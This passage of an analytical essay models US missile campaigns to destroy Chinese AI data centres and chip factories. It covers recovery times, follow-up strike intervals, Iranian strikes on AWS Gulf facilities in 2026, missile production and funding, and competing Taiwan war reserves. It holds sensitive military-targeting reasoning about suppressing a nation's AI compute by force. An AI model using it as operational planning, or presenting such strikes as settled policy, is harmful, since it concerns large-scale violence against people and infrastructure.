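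The other reason is that surviving chips may not work well together. In 2025, Epoch AI described China's domestic supply as split among many developers and prone to defects, which makes large training runs much harder, though not impossible. A thousand small groups of mixed chips would help a frontier project less than one large cluster of the same total capacity, but they would still be useful for experiments and running finished models.

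### Why chip factories matter more early than late

Destroying a data centre removes existing chips, while destroying a chip factory prevents the defender from making more. The effect of destroying a factory depends on how many more chips the defender needs. If a programme has 100 units of capacity and needs 800, stopping production leaves it 700 units short. If it needs only 110, it is 10 units short and may be able to get those from other users.

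Few factories make or package the most advanced chips, and the model's author expects that destroying them would remove more than 90 per cent of future capacity for years. An early strike on these factories could therefore gain more time per missile than any strike on data centres. But the evidence that might persuade a president to attack China would probably arrive only after the programme had produced alarming systems and installed most of the chips it needed.

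This result may not apply directly to an American attack on China, because the model's attacker hits the main chipmakers in both Taiwan and China. Taiwan's factories mainly supply the United States, which is very unlikely to bomb them, so an American attack would hit only the chipmakers in China. China could still smuggle in foreign chips, though the United States can restrict legal sales through export controls without using missiles.

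### Would China keep building?

The short delay in the single-strike scenario depends on construction continuing at the planned pace. The model's author acknowledges that private investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for buildings that an enemy might bomb. The results therefore apply to a government determined to keep building and willing to replace any private money that is withdrawn.

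China seems more likely than most countries to behave this way. The state already directs a great deal of investment, and an attack on its territory would make the programme a matter of national survival. But China may be unable to get enough chips to grow as planned, however much it is willing to spend. In the earlier example, capacity was doubling every year and returned to its old level 11 months after a strike that destroyed 90 per cent. If planned growth were 50 per cent a year, recovery would take 19 months, and at 25 per cent almost three years.

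The model also assumes that China has about 14 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, falling to 9 per cent by the time of the strike. The 14 per cent figure relies on two estimates from ChinaTalk. One is the chip count used earlier for the number of sites, and the other works backwards from the computation that Chinese companies need to train and run their models. The second estimate came to almost the same total, which is reassuring, although its author, Nick Corvino, calls the method less precise. But the chip count has a wide range, which corresponds to a share of 9 to 24 per cent if the world total implied by the central estimate is right.

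The estimated fall to 9 per cent assumes that the United States and its allies partly close off legal imports, smuggling and the use of data centres abroad. This is a reasonable guess about policy, but if these routes stay more open than assumed, China would recover faster than modelled.

### How much depends on better algorithms

Algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part of the model and the main reason for its limit of three years. If researchers halve the computation needed for a given result every year, a programme left with a tenth of its chips would regain its old effective capacity in about 3.3 years without installing any new ones.

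The model's author expects progress to be especially fast near the end, because AI systems would do much of the research. If AI speeds up research only a little, or if the best ideas require large experiments, losing most of the chips would also slow work on algorithms and lengthen the delay. The model already makes progress depend on computing capacity, but nobody knows how strong that dependence would be after a 90 per cent loss.

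*Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that gains in algorithms and hardware, including ways to train one model across many locations, will eventually make big data centres unnecessary for advancing beyond the current frontier. If that happens, missiles will be a poor tool for stopping AI, however many the United States owns. The prediction is plausible in the long run, but companies are still building gigawatt campuses, which suggests that they expect concentrated computing to be valuable for some years.

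### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Iran's attacks on Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), are the best real-world evidence of how data centres recover from repeated strikes. AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of one or more data centres with separate power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails.

- **1–2 March 2026:** Drones hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone lands close to a facility in Bahrain. AWS had initially blamed unspecified "objects" for a fire at one of the sites. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* reproduces its later statement, which attributed the damage to drone strikes. Fire suppression added water damage to the structural damage and power cuts. Tom's Hardware reported that two of the three Emirati zones were out of action.
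- **23 March:** Drone activity disrupts the Bahrain region again. In The National's *AWS Bahrain operations disrupted for second time this month* (2026), AWS asks customers in the affected regions to keep moving their work elsewhere.
- **Around 1 April:** Iran strikes an Amazon facility in Bahrain, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. Amazon declines to comment on any specific strike. A second Bahrain zone fails that month, and the whole region becomes unavailable.
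- **21 July:** After a June ceasefire collapses, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claim to have destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. BTW Media found no confirmation from Amazon, Bahrain or the United States, and no sign of new damage on the AWS status page.
- **15 September:** AWS says that it cannot restore access to the Bahrain region or to one of the Emirati zones.

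AWS warned at the start that recovery would be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage", as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported. The September update, which Reuters obtained, confirmed this. According to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, AWS had exhausted every option for recovering the data and resources that customers had not moved out of Bahrain in time. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) describes the loss as permanent. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, almost a year after the first strikes. In the Emirates, it was replacing equipment and trying to recover the other two zones.

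A few drones and near misses therefore put a cloud region out of service for more than half a year. The long outage is weak evidence that follow-up waves would rarely be needed, because Amazon had little reason to hurry. The war was still going on, and BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* reports that the company had warned customers of continuing instability. Customers could also use AWS data centres elsewhere. A government that believed it was in a race for AGI would accept far more risk and expense to rebuild.

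Customers recovered much faster than the buildings. Most of those in Bahrain had already moved their work when the second zone failed in April. The move took weeks and was comparable to reassigning chips. Moving a large AI training run would be harder because it needs thousands of suitable chips that nobody else is using. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that shortages of computing capacity are already holding back Chinese AI companies, so China would have to take most of the chips from existing users.

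The July claim is weak evidence of further damage. If it is true, Iran used several cruise missiles on a region that had been out of service for more than three months. An attacker short of missiles needs to know which sites are working before it launches a follow-up wave.

### Buildings come back faster than chips

How long China would need to build a replacement data centre is hard to establish from public information. Two foreign projects give a rough range:

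- In 2024 the American company xAI said that it had built its first large cluster, of 100,000 chips, in 122 days. It used an existing factory building and had the chips on order.
- In the Emirates, work on a new one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE began in 2025, and its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

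China builds large infrastructure quickly, so four months to convert an existing building and one to two years to build a large new campus seem like reasonable estimates. Sites already under construction when the first wave of strikes hit could open sooner.

Chips would probably take longer to replace. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. The main limit is high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that advanced AI chips need and Chinese companies make in small quantities. Huawei has partly filled the gap with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

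SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, conservatively estimates that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, will have advanced production capacity of 60,000 silicon wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If all of that went to Huawei's AI processors, it could yield tens of millions a year. This is compatible with Epoch's lower figure, because a finished AI chip also needs memory, and China can make far more processors than it has memory for. For the next year or two, Epoch's figure is therefore the better guide to how quickly China could replace its losses.

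These percentages give rough estimates in H100-equivalents. If China's 2.8 million are 14 per cent of the world's capacity, the world has about 20 million. Assuming Nvidia supplies another 20 million in 2026, doubling the total, Huawei would produce at most 800,000, or about 200,000 if it had only Chinese-made memory.

China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its territory, so destroying 90 per cent would remove roughly 1.6 million. Replacing them would take Huawei about two years at the higher rate and eight at the lower one. Other Chinese chipmakers and smugglers would shorten both periods, and Huawei's output should grow if its factories survive. But even two years is much longer than in the earlier example, in which China regained its old capacity in under a year.

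### What dispersal and hardening cost

The defender can also make the next wave of strikes harder. The Emirates began reviewing their plans soon after the Iranian attacks. A five-gigawatt AI project, originally planned as one campus of 10 square miles, will probably become a network of data centres spread across the country, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* lists other measures under discussion, including interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. Some facilities that handle sensitive data might be built underground or inside mountains.

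Reuters could not determine how much these changes would add to the cost or the schedule, and the company leading the project said work was progressing as planned. The Modern War Institute found that investors had not been fully scared off the region and that multi-gigawatt projects were still going ahead in Saudi Arabia and Oman. These reports modestly support the assumption that construction would continue under attack, though a developer in Oman is in much less danger than one in China would be during a suppression campaign.

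The first gigawatt of the Emirati project costs $30 billion. If protection added 10 per cent, the defender would spend another $3 billion, the price of about 1,150 JASSM-ERs today, and would still lose heavily if the protection failed. The high case for a first wave has 80 JASSM-ERs launched at each site. These cost about $210 million, less than 1 per cent of the price of that gigawatt. The exchange strongly favours the attacker financially, but the attacker's main constraint is the number of missiles that exist, because it could not buy an extra thousand next month at any price.

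Dispersing chips among distant sites also slows training unless the developers have good methods for distributed training, because chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly. Each site needs its own power, staff and defences too. China would therefore have to choose between large clusters, which suit frontier training but are easier to find and hit, and small ones, which are safer but less useful.

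Concealment could make that choice easier. CSIS expects China to hide both its strengths and its weaknesses in computing, and China would have even more reason to do so after an attack. An attacker might see only some of the new capacity. The model's persistent scenario, in which the attacker finds and destroys 90 per cent of new capacity every month, looks very optimistic if the government is trying to hide it.

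### How often follow-up waves would be needed

The chip estimates can be used to roughly calculate the time between waves. Suppose the first wave leaves 180,000 of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China, and the attacker strikes again once capacity has returned to some share of its old level. Also assume that China adds either 800,000 or 200,000 H100-equivalents a year, at a steady rate, and has enough buildings to house them.

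Better algorithms shorten the time to the first follow-up wave of strikes, because China needs fewer chips to regain the same effective capacity. The table gives this time with no algorithmic progress and with progress that halves the required computation each year.

| Effective capacity that triggers a new wave | Chips added each year | No algorithmic progress | Needed computation halves yearly |
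|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent of the old level | 800,000 | 5 months | 4 months |
| 30 per cent | 200,000 | 22 months | 9 months |
| 50 per cent | 800,000 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 50 per cent | 200,000 | 43 months | 14 months |

A reasonable estimate is one follow-up wave every six months to two years. The shortest intervals are possible only if China has empty or half-finished buildings ready for the chips, and the longest require both a severe memory shortage and no improvement in algorithms. Destroying chip factories in the first wave would lengthen the intervals, while large-scale smuggling would shorten them.

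Waiting longer between waves saves fewer missiles than it might seem to, because every new site needs to be hit once, whether the attacker comes monthly or yearly. The missiles used each year in follow-up waves are roughly:

*c* = *n* × *h* / *q* + *w* × *d*

Here *n* is the number of new or repaired sites each year, *w* is the number of waves, and *d* is the number of missiles used against air defences in each wave. As before, *h* is the number of hits wanted on each site and *q* is the share of missiles that arrive and work. Less frequent waves reduce only the second part, and they also give the new capacity more time to do useful work before the attacker destroys it.

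If algorithms do improve that fast, hitting new sites will eventually not be enough. The computation needed for a given result would halve every year, so the 180,000 H100-equivalents that survived the first wave would by themselves match 30 per cent of China's old effective capacity after about 19 months, and 50 per cent after 28 months. To keep China below either level for longer, the attacker would also have to find and destroy the surviving chips, which are likely to be in the smallest or best hidden sites.

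## How fast the missiles are replaced

New long-range missiles start arriving about three and a half years after the money becomes available. A follow-up wave of strikes in 2028 or 2029 would therefore depend mostly on missiles the Pentagon has already ordered, and a larger budget now would add few before 2030.

### From appropriation to delivery

Park divides the wait into three stages. The Pentagon first negotiates and signs a contract, then the manufacturer gathers parts and builds the first missile, and the rest of that year's order, called a lot, follows over several months. For the JASSMs in the fiscal 2027 budget, the forecast works out roughly as follows:

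- **October 2026:** The fiscal year begins.
- **April 2027:** The Pentagon signs the contract, six months into the fiscal year.
- **April 2030:** The first missile arrives, 36 months after the contract.
- **March 2031:** The last missile arrives, another 11 months later.

The missiles in this lot would arrive, on average, about four years after the fiscal year began. They may take longer, since Congress had not passed the budget by early December.

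Budget documents list three production rates for each missile: the minimum that keeps the production line open, an economical rate with one eight-hour shift five days a week, and the maximum possible with several shifts and the existing tools. Reaching the maximum is slow and expensive because the company has to hire people and resolve parts shortages. Going beyond it requires new tools and often new buildings.

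### Tomahawk: late 2030

The Navy requested 785 Tomahawks for fiscal 2027, about nine times the average of 86 bought each year over the past decade. CSIS expects the first of the 785 to arrive in March 2030, after 34 months of production, which implies a contract in about May 2027. CSIS expects the stock to return to its prewar level in late 2030.

Those dates imply that very few Tomahawks will arrive before 2030. If the 785 arrive evenly over a year, the Navy will have received about 520 to 650 of them by late 2030. Older orders would then have to supply the other 350 to 480 needed to replace the 1,000 fired at Iran. About 170 of these were due between the start of the war and the end of 2026. That leaves 180 to 310 to arrive over the next 38 months, or roughly 60 to 100 a year.

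This is close to the average number bought, as expected. It may be a little low, because the budget documents generally omit delivery dates for missiles bought with reconciliation money, and Congress provided a good deal of that money for munitions in 2025.

Tomahawk orders fell so far that a further cut might have closed the production line in Tucson, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by United Daily News, a Taiwanese news organisation. Expanding production after a closure would have taken much longer than expanding it from a low rate. Contracts to fit older missiles with new navigation systems kept the plant going.

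Sources differ on the size of the new request. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* counts 1,049 Tomahawks for the Navy and Army together. Subtracting CSIS's count of 785 for the Navy leaves 264 for the Army. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Operation Epic Fury and the Tomahawk Shortage* gives 1,512 for the Navy alone, which doesn't match either CSIS count. The Navy's 785 is the best figure for a campaign against China, because the Army's missiles would need launch sites on friendly territory within range.

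### JASSM: sooner, but perhaps not within a year

JASSM is in a much better position because the Air Force kept buying it. Purchases have averaged nearly 500 a year for a decade, and production already appears to be near its maximum rate. Park therefore expects the stock to recover within several months to a year, even though American aircraft fired more than 1,100 of the missiles.

Replacing 1,100 missiles within a year looks too fast. CSIS figures show 484 JASSM deliveries in 2026, and at that rate replacement would take about 27 months, until the middle of 2028. Finishing within a year would require deliveries to more than double. That could happen if several past orders arrive at once, but over several years deliveries can't exceed the number bought. An average of about 500 a year is a safer assumption.

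The new missiles will be more useful than the average JASSM in stock, because they should all be longer-range versions. Replacing 1,100 missiles would bring the JASSM-ER stock back to about 2,300.

Lockheed Martin builds JASSM and LRASM on a shared production line. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Budget Plan Seeks to Boost Munitions* describes the two missiles as nearly identical in appearance, and two Air Force contracts awarded in 2024 covered both. When the line is full, building 100 more LRASMs could mean building 100 fewer JASSMs, or about a fifth of a year's deliveries.

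Purchases are the best available guide to how many LRASMs the line makes. The Air Force planned to buy 114 in 2026 and requested 156 for 2027, and the Navy buys some too. American demand for JASSMs and LRASMs combined is therefore at least 600 a year. If the Pentagon decided it needed anti-ship missiles more urgently, JASSM deliveries could fall even with the factory working at full speed.

### Sixty Tomahawks a year, or a thousand?

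Published figures for Tomahawk production differ by a factor of more than 15. Most of them can be right, because they measure different things.

| Published figure | What it appears to measure |
|---|---|
| About 60 a year | The latest regular American order, though press reports call it output |
| 86 a year | Average American purchases over a decade |
| About 90 a year | The minimum rate that keeps the factory going |
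| 15 a month, or 180 a year | Deliveries to the Pentagon |
| Under 200 a year | Output in recent years |
| Over 400 in 2026 | Expected output this year |
| Over 1,000 a year | A goal for future production |

Gulf News' *Pentagon ramps up munitions output amid depleted stockpiles from Iran war* gives the better measure of current Tomahawk deliveries, by a wide margin. Its figure is 15 a month, or 180 a year, which is close to the 207 that CSIS expected for 2026. The lowest figure is the most misleading. It comes from *Raytheon lands $22.9B contract to boost Tomahawk production*, a news report from August, which says that the company "currently makes just 60 Tomahawks a year". The 60 is probably the size of an order, since CSIS records a request for 57 in fiscal 2026, and missiles from that order will not arrive for years.

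The Wall Street Journal's figure of over 400 comes from unnamed sources, but other evidence makes it plausible. RTX (2026), Raytheon's parent company, says it delivered three times as many Tomahawks in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025. Bloomberg counted about 100 new missiles in 2025. If half of those came in the first six months, RTX delivered about 150 in the first half of 2026 and would need about 250 more in the second half to reach 400.

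The company's February announcement also fits a current Tomahawk output of 400 a year better than 60. According to BizTUCSON's *Raytheon, U.S. Department of War Reach Landmark Agreements to Increase Missile Production*, production of many of the missiles covered by the new agreements would grow to two to four times existing rates. If that included Tomahawk, a goal of 1,000 a year would imply current output of 250 to 500.

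If RTX makes 400 Tomahawks this year and about 200 go to American forces, the rest would go to allies. The goal of 1,000 a year also includes foreign sales and the anti-ship version of the missile, so even if RTX met it, the Navy would add fewer than 1,000 land-attack Tomahawks a year.

### Whether Congress has paid

On 17 August, the Navy awarded Raytheon a seven-year, $22.9 billion contract to raise Tomahawk production to more than 1,000 a year. Congress had already authorised multiyear purchases of eight munitions, including Tomahawk, JASSM-ER and LRASM, but had not fully funded the Tomahawk contract. United Daily News reports that the order, which took more than a year to negotiate, will not be final until Congress fully funds it.

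Fiscal 2027 began without a full-year budget. A temporary funding law expires on 11 December, and Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House is preparing for another that would last until 31 March. Such laws normally hold spending at existing levels and restrict increases in production. The White House has therefore asked for exceptions for missiles and warned Congress about the consequences of refusing.

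*White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that the two services buying the Tomahawk might owe as much as $4.4 billion in cancellation charges unless Congress funds its production by June 2027. *Pentagon Warns US Taxpayers Could Owe Lockheed Martin and RTX* (IBTimes UK) reports that JASSM purchases could fall 347 missiles short and that charges across all the missile programmes could exceed $10 billion. These are the administration's projections, and they are based on incomplete agreements. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute questioned whether the warning was accurate or just posturing, and saw little chance that Congress would include the request in the stopgap funding law.

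Much of the full-year request is also uncertain. The Air Force wants to raise missile procurement funding from $3.7 billion in 2026 to $11.4 billion in 2027. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Plans Major Boost in Spending and Research on Mass-Producing Munitions* reports that $4.56 billion of the 2027 amount depends on a reconciliation bill. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, says Congress has run out of time to pass one, according to Defense Daily's *White House Seeks Exemptions In Next CR For Munitions Boosts*. Democrats will control both chambers from January and could change the request further.

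Park argued that "the problem today isn't money; it's time", because both parties support buying more missiles. That was a fair reading of the politics, but late funding also delays deliveries. If the money comes six months late, the first of the 785 Tomahawks could arrive in September 2030 instead of March. The delay might be shorter if the Pentagon can use the contract it has already negotiated, or start work with money from earlier years.

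A cut in the request might not reduce deliveries by the same proportion. Experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *The Pentagon wants a 188 percent bump for missile procurement* (2026) agreed that the $70.5 billion munitions request far exceeds what industry can produce, and they expected the Pentagon to spread the money over several years. Even if Congress had approved the full request on time, some of the money would therefore have gone unspent until factories expanded.

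CNAS's *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget* calls the budget necessary but insufficient, despite the large increase in purchases. The delivery dates support that judgement. A single year's budget can buy a large lot for 2030, but manufacturers need orders in later years to justify permanently larger factories. The Pentagon's acting comptroller said that companies would face penalties if they failed to increase production as agreed, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's Munitions Acceleration Council identifies 14 critical weapons for 2027* (2026).

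The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 19 November that the Pentagon has no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what the armed forces need, and no office with authority to carry out such a plan. The council created in July 2025 to speed up missile production still had no signed charter in November 2026 (John, 2026, *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild*).

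The public GAO report doesn't name the missiles in short supply, because the Pentagon considered that too sensitive to release. The report therefore can't be used to check the CSIS delivery estimates, but it makes the highest production forecasts harder to believe. GAO warned that without a plan, the Pentagon could leave some stocks low while buying more of other munitions than it needs. The Pentagon generally agreed with GAO's recommendations, which include writing a plan and choosing an office to run it.

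### Motors, engines, warheads and magnets

A missile factory can't assemble missiles faster than its suppliers send parts. Solid rocket motors appear to be the tightest constraint on Tomahawk production. Each missile needs one as a booster to push it out of the launcher and up to flying speed. JASSM doesn't need a booster because it is launched from a moving aircraft.

L3Harris is effectively the only maker of Tomahawk boosters. Georgetown Security Studies Review reports that the Pentagon is investing $1 billion in the company's missile business, and that L3Harris expects new facilities in Arkansas by 2027 and in Virginia by 2031. Several newer companies make rocket motors too, but not all of their motors fit a Tomahawk.

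In November, Raytheon chose Ursa Major and the American arm of the Italian company Avio as a second source for the Tomahawk's booster. According to Defense Daily's *Ursa Major And Avio Team Up To Develop New Rocket Motor*, they still have to design, develop and qualify it, which will take several years. They will probably add little to the supply before the end of the decade. Until then, a serious problem at L3Harris could hold up the whole Tomahawk line, however much Raytheon expands its own plants.

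After launch, both Tomahawk and JASSM-ER fly on small jet engines from Williams International, so a large increase in production of one missile could leave fewer engines for the other. Much less public evidence exists about the supply of these engines than about rocket motors, so it is hard to say which would limit production first.

Warheads are another possible limit, because filling them with explosive requires specialised equipment and trained staff. L3Harris does this work for Tomahawk today, so the missile depends on one company for two critical steps. The Navy is adding a second source at its weapons centre in China Lake, California. The Vanguard USA's *China Lake Opens Mixer to Produce Tomahawk Warheads* (2026) reports that the centre opened a larger explosives mixer on 9 November and expects to reach its production rate around June 2027.

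China Lake had filled only seven warheads by then, all for inspection, on an older machine. More than a dozen new employees need about a year of training before they can work alone, and some parts and materials take up to a year to arrive. These delays are fairly ordinary and should end well before the 785 Tomahawks are due. The China Lake project therefore makes a production increase around 2028 more plausible, but it can't raise output much in 2027.

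The dependence on Chinese minerals is more awkward, since China would be the target. Tomahawks use permanent magnets made from rare earth elements in their motors, fin controls and guidance electronics. China mines roughly 60 per cent of the world's rare earths, refines nearly 90 per cent, and is the leading maker of the magnets. It already restricts exports and would presumably stop them entirely after an American attack.

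The United States is trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese magnets. The Pentagon has partnered with MP Materials, an American mining company, with the aim of making 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year by 2028. American magnet imports from China fell by 22.5 per cent in early 2026. Georgetown Security Studies Review treats this as a sign of success, but imports would also fall if China were withholding magnets that American companies still wanted.

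Missiles need only small quantities of magnets, which makes this problem easier to manage. If each missile used 10 kilograms, an invented figure that is probably too high, 1,000 missiles would need 10 tonnes, or a thousandth of the planned American output. The government could buy a reserve or take magnets from less important commercial users. It would be harder to manage a shortage of a particular grade that few factories outside China can make.

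### What allies have ordered

Allies have already bought many of the missiles that American factories will make in the next few years. Japan is due 400 Tomahawks, Australia has bought more than 200 and the Netherlands 175, a total of at least 775. Allies have also ordered nearly 1,200 JASSMs in the past five years, including 821 for Poland and 120 for the Netherlands.

The United States could keep some of these missiles and fill the allies' orders later. It appears to have done this with THAAD interceptors, and Japan's Tomahawks may also be late because the Pentagon wants to refill its own stocks first. This could add a few hundred missiles to American stocks before 2030, but only once, and later production would have to fill the delayed orders.

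Delaying Japan's and Australia's missiles could also undermine the campaign, because it would give both countries another reason to refuse the use of their bases. But a missile delivered to Japan could still help deter or fight China, so the loss to the coalition as a whole is smaller than the loss to the American stockpile.

### Deliveries from 2027 to 2030

The table estimates how many Tomahawks and JASSM-ERs American forces will receive each year after allied orders. It counts future longer-range versions of JASSM as JASSM-ERs and leaves out LRASM.

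| Year | Tomahawk: low | Tomahawk: high | JASSM-ER: low | JASSM-ER: high | Both: low | Both: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 75 | 350 | 400 | 800 | 475 | 1,150 |
| 2028 | 75 | 500 | 400 | 500 | 475 | 1,000 |
| 2029 | 75 | 650 | 400 | 500 | 475 | 1,150 |
| 2030 | 200 | 800 | 225 | 500 | 425 | 1,300 |

In the low Tomahawk case, deliveries until 2030 reflect the small orders of the past. The case then assumes that Congress pays for half of the 785 missiles, six months late. The low JASSM case assumes that LRASM or allied orders take about 80 missiles a year from current deliveries, and that the fiscal 2027 order is 347 missiles short of a normal 500, which reduces deliveries from April 2030.

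In the high Tomahawk case, total output rises steadily from 400 missiles in 2026 to 1,000 in 2030, and allies receive 200 a year. This is very optimistic. Known orders would run out during 2028, so the new contract would have to produce missiles within about two years instead of nearly three. American forces would probably also have to take some missiles that allies had ordered first. In the high JASSM case, a large batch arrives in 2027 and restores the prewar stock by about the end of that year. After that, 500 missiles arrive each year.

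If deliveries follow existing schedules, American forces will receive about 550 Tomahawks and JASSM-ERs combined each year from 2027 to 2029. They will receive over 1,100 in 2030 if Congress also funds the full Tomahawk order on time. The 550 figure is much closer to the low case than the high one, and it is the better assumption for a campaign that begins soon. More than four-fifths of those 550 missiles would be JASSM-ERs, so bombers could reload from new production much sooner than ships could.

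These numbers are upper limits on *p*, because the armed forces will want many of the new missiles to refill stocks for other wars. Reaching them would also require the factories and their suppliers to keep working normally during a conflict with China.

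## Taiwan and the other claims on the same missiles

The United States bought its long-range missiles for other wars, the most demanding of which would be defending Taiwan against a Chinese invasion. Commanders keep a war reserve of missiles that their war plans depend on. A president can release these for another purpose, as happened in March, when JASSM-ERs left the Pacific for the war with Iran. Missiles that stay in reserve do not count towards *S*, the number the United States can spare for AI facilities.

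### The CSIS invasion games

The best public evidence on munitions use in a Taiwan war comes from a war game that CSIS ran 24 times. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes the game, which modelled a Chinese amphibious invasion in 2026. Three runs used a base scenario with the assumptions the team considered most likely. The other runs changed those assumptions to see which mattered.

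One team played China and the other played the United States, Taiwan and Japan, with two or three players on each side. Dice, results tables and computer programs decided the combat, under rules that stayed the same in every run. The designers based some rules on history, such as the landings in Normandy and the Falklands, and others on weapons data. Cancian, Cancian and colleagues add in *Conflict in the Western Pacific and the Defense Industrial Base*, a set of slides for a House committee, that players had to follow their best strategy rather than predict what the real governments would do.

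China failed to conquer Taiwan in most of the runs. American submarines, bombers and fighters crippled the invasion fleet while Taiwanese troops held the beaches. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships, and 90 per cent of the aircraft losses happened on the ground.

Two of the recommendations are directly relevant to strikes on AI facilities. Cancian and colleagues advise the armed forces not to plan on striking the Chinese mainland, because the president might refuse permission given the risk of escalation with a nuclear power. They also advise against planning to fly over the mainland, because China's air defences are too strong, strikes there take a long time to affect the fighting, and missions around Taiwan have priority. Strikes on data centres would probably take even longer than most to affect an invasion that might be decided in a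 few weeks.

### How many missiles the players fired

CSIS's *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* gave the missile counts in the same month and warned that some long-range munitions would run out in less than a week. The total of more than 5,000 missiles in three weeks is an average, which The Maritime Executive breaks down by type. The later slides give very different figures for two of the missiles.

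| Missile | Fired in three weeks, *Empty Bins* | Fired in three weeks, later slides |
|---|---|---|
| JASSM, both versions | 4,000 | 500, all JASSM-ER |
| LRASM | 450 | 440 |
| Harpoon, an older anti-ship missile | 400 | Not listed |
| Tomahawk | 400 | Few |

The two sources agree on how long the LRASM stock would last. The players used it up in less than a week in every run, and the slides give a figure of three to seven days.

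The estimates of JASSM use probably differ because the players had different supplies. When *Empty Bins* appeared, the Air Force had more than 4,000 JASSMs, according to Defense Daily, and the players fired about 4,000. In the slides' scenario, the Pacific command has 500 JASSM-ERs in 2028, and the players fired all of them. Because the players used nearly everything they had in both cases, neither figure shows how many missiles would have been enough. The slides also put the total JASSM-ER stock in 2024 at only 400, which is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's figure of 2,300 two years later. The larger estimate of JASSM use therefore seems more reliable.

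*Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?*, which Seth Jones wrote for CSIS after the Iran ceasefire, gives a newer and higher estimate. It says the United States could use hundreds of LRASMs and thousands of JASSM-ERs in the first week. This is physically possible, since 50 bombers that each carried 20 missiles and flew every three days could launch about 2,300 in a week. But that is about twice the number of JASSM-ERs that now exist.

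How much Taiwan's defence needs the JASSM-ER also depends on whether the missile can hit ships. Trench Art attributes the victories in the games largely to bombers firing the JASSM-ER, but says only that the missile "may" work over water. If it can't hit moving ships, it is a poor substitute for the LRASM once those run out. It would still be useful against ports, airfields and troops ashore, though some of those targets are on the mainland.

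The Tomahawk matters less in the opening weeks because most of the ships that carry it stay out of range until the fourth week, but a long war would eventually need more Tomahawks. These figures apply only to an invasion. China might instead try a blockade, which CSIS studied in a separate series of 26 games, according to its *Report Launch*.

### Doubts about the Taiwan plans

In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that some administration officials believed the United States "couldn't fully execute" its plans to defend Taiwan if China invaded in the near term. The officials said refilling some stocks could take up to six years and the government was discussing changes to the plans, according to the Kyiv Post. They saw no sign that a war was imminent. Middle East Eye's *Heavy weapons use in Iran war sparks concerns over US readiness* adds that the shortage could expose American troops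 to greater risk.

Other officials rejected this. One told the press that there was "no shortage of munitions", and another that the armed forces had more than enough to carry out any operation the president ordered. The Pentagon gave the same assurance to Cohen and Bertrand (2026), in *US at risk of running out of missiles*, and later to Altman. Winkie and Cohen (2026), in *US weapons stockpiles continue to dwindle with permanent end to Iran war*, note that the spokesman's statement of 28 July was identical to two he had sent CNN since April. Because the statement stayed the same while the stocks changed, it is weak evidence of their current size.

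In August, The Jerusalem Post reported that officials had described the situation as "beyond critical", though this may repeat the April assessment. The November update from CSIS independently supports the officials' concern, concluding that "against China, there is great concern", as quoted by J News Network.

A force that cannot fully execute its plan will not necessarily lose, because plans usually include a margin. In the games, the defence often succeeded even after the best anti-ship missiles had run out.

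### How large a war reserve

The Pentagon doesn't publish how many missiles it reserves for Taiwan, but three public sources give a range. JINSA (2026), a Washington think tank, proposes a minimum stock of 3.5 times what the United States used in 39 days against Iran. That comes to 2,975 Tomahawks and 3,850 JASSM-ERs, both well above the remaining stocks.

The table applies each source to the best estimates of the remaining stock, 2,100 Tomahawks and 1,200 JASSM-ERs.

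| Basis for the reserve | Tomahawks reserved | JASSM-ERs reserved | Left for AI facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later CSIS slides | Few | 500 | Almost 2,800 |
| *Empty Bins* | 400 | All | 1,700 |
| JINSA | All | All | None |

JINSA's rule is easy to apply but not well suited to China. A war with Iran is a poor guide to the mix of weapons a war at sea would need. The rule's result also depends heavily on how many missiles were fired. JINSA's Tomahawk figure implies the Navy fired 850. If it fired 1,000, the same rule would require 3,500.

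*Empty Bins*, the most useful of the three, suggests that *S* is about 1,700, all Tomahawks. With the low stock estimate of 1,600 Tomahawks, *S* would be 1,200. Both figures are generous because they include missiles that might be needed in the fourth week of a Taiwan war, when more ships would come into range, or in any other war. A cautious planner could therefore reasonably put *S* at zero.

### Strikes long before a Taiwan war

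How much the two missions conflict depends on when the strikes happen. The direct competition is over JASSM-ER and Tomahawk, not LRASM.

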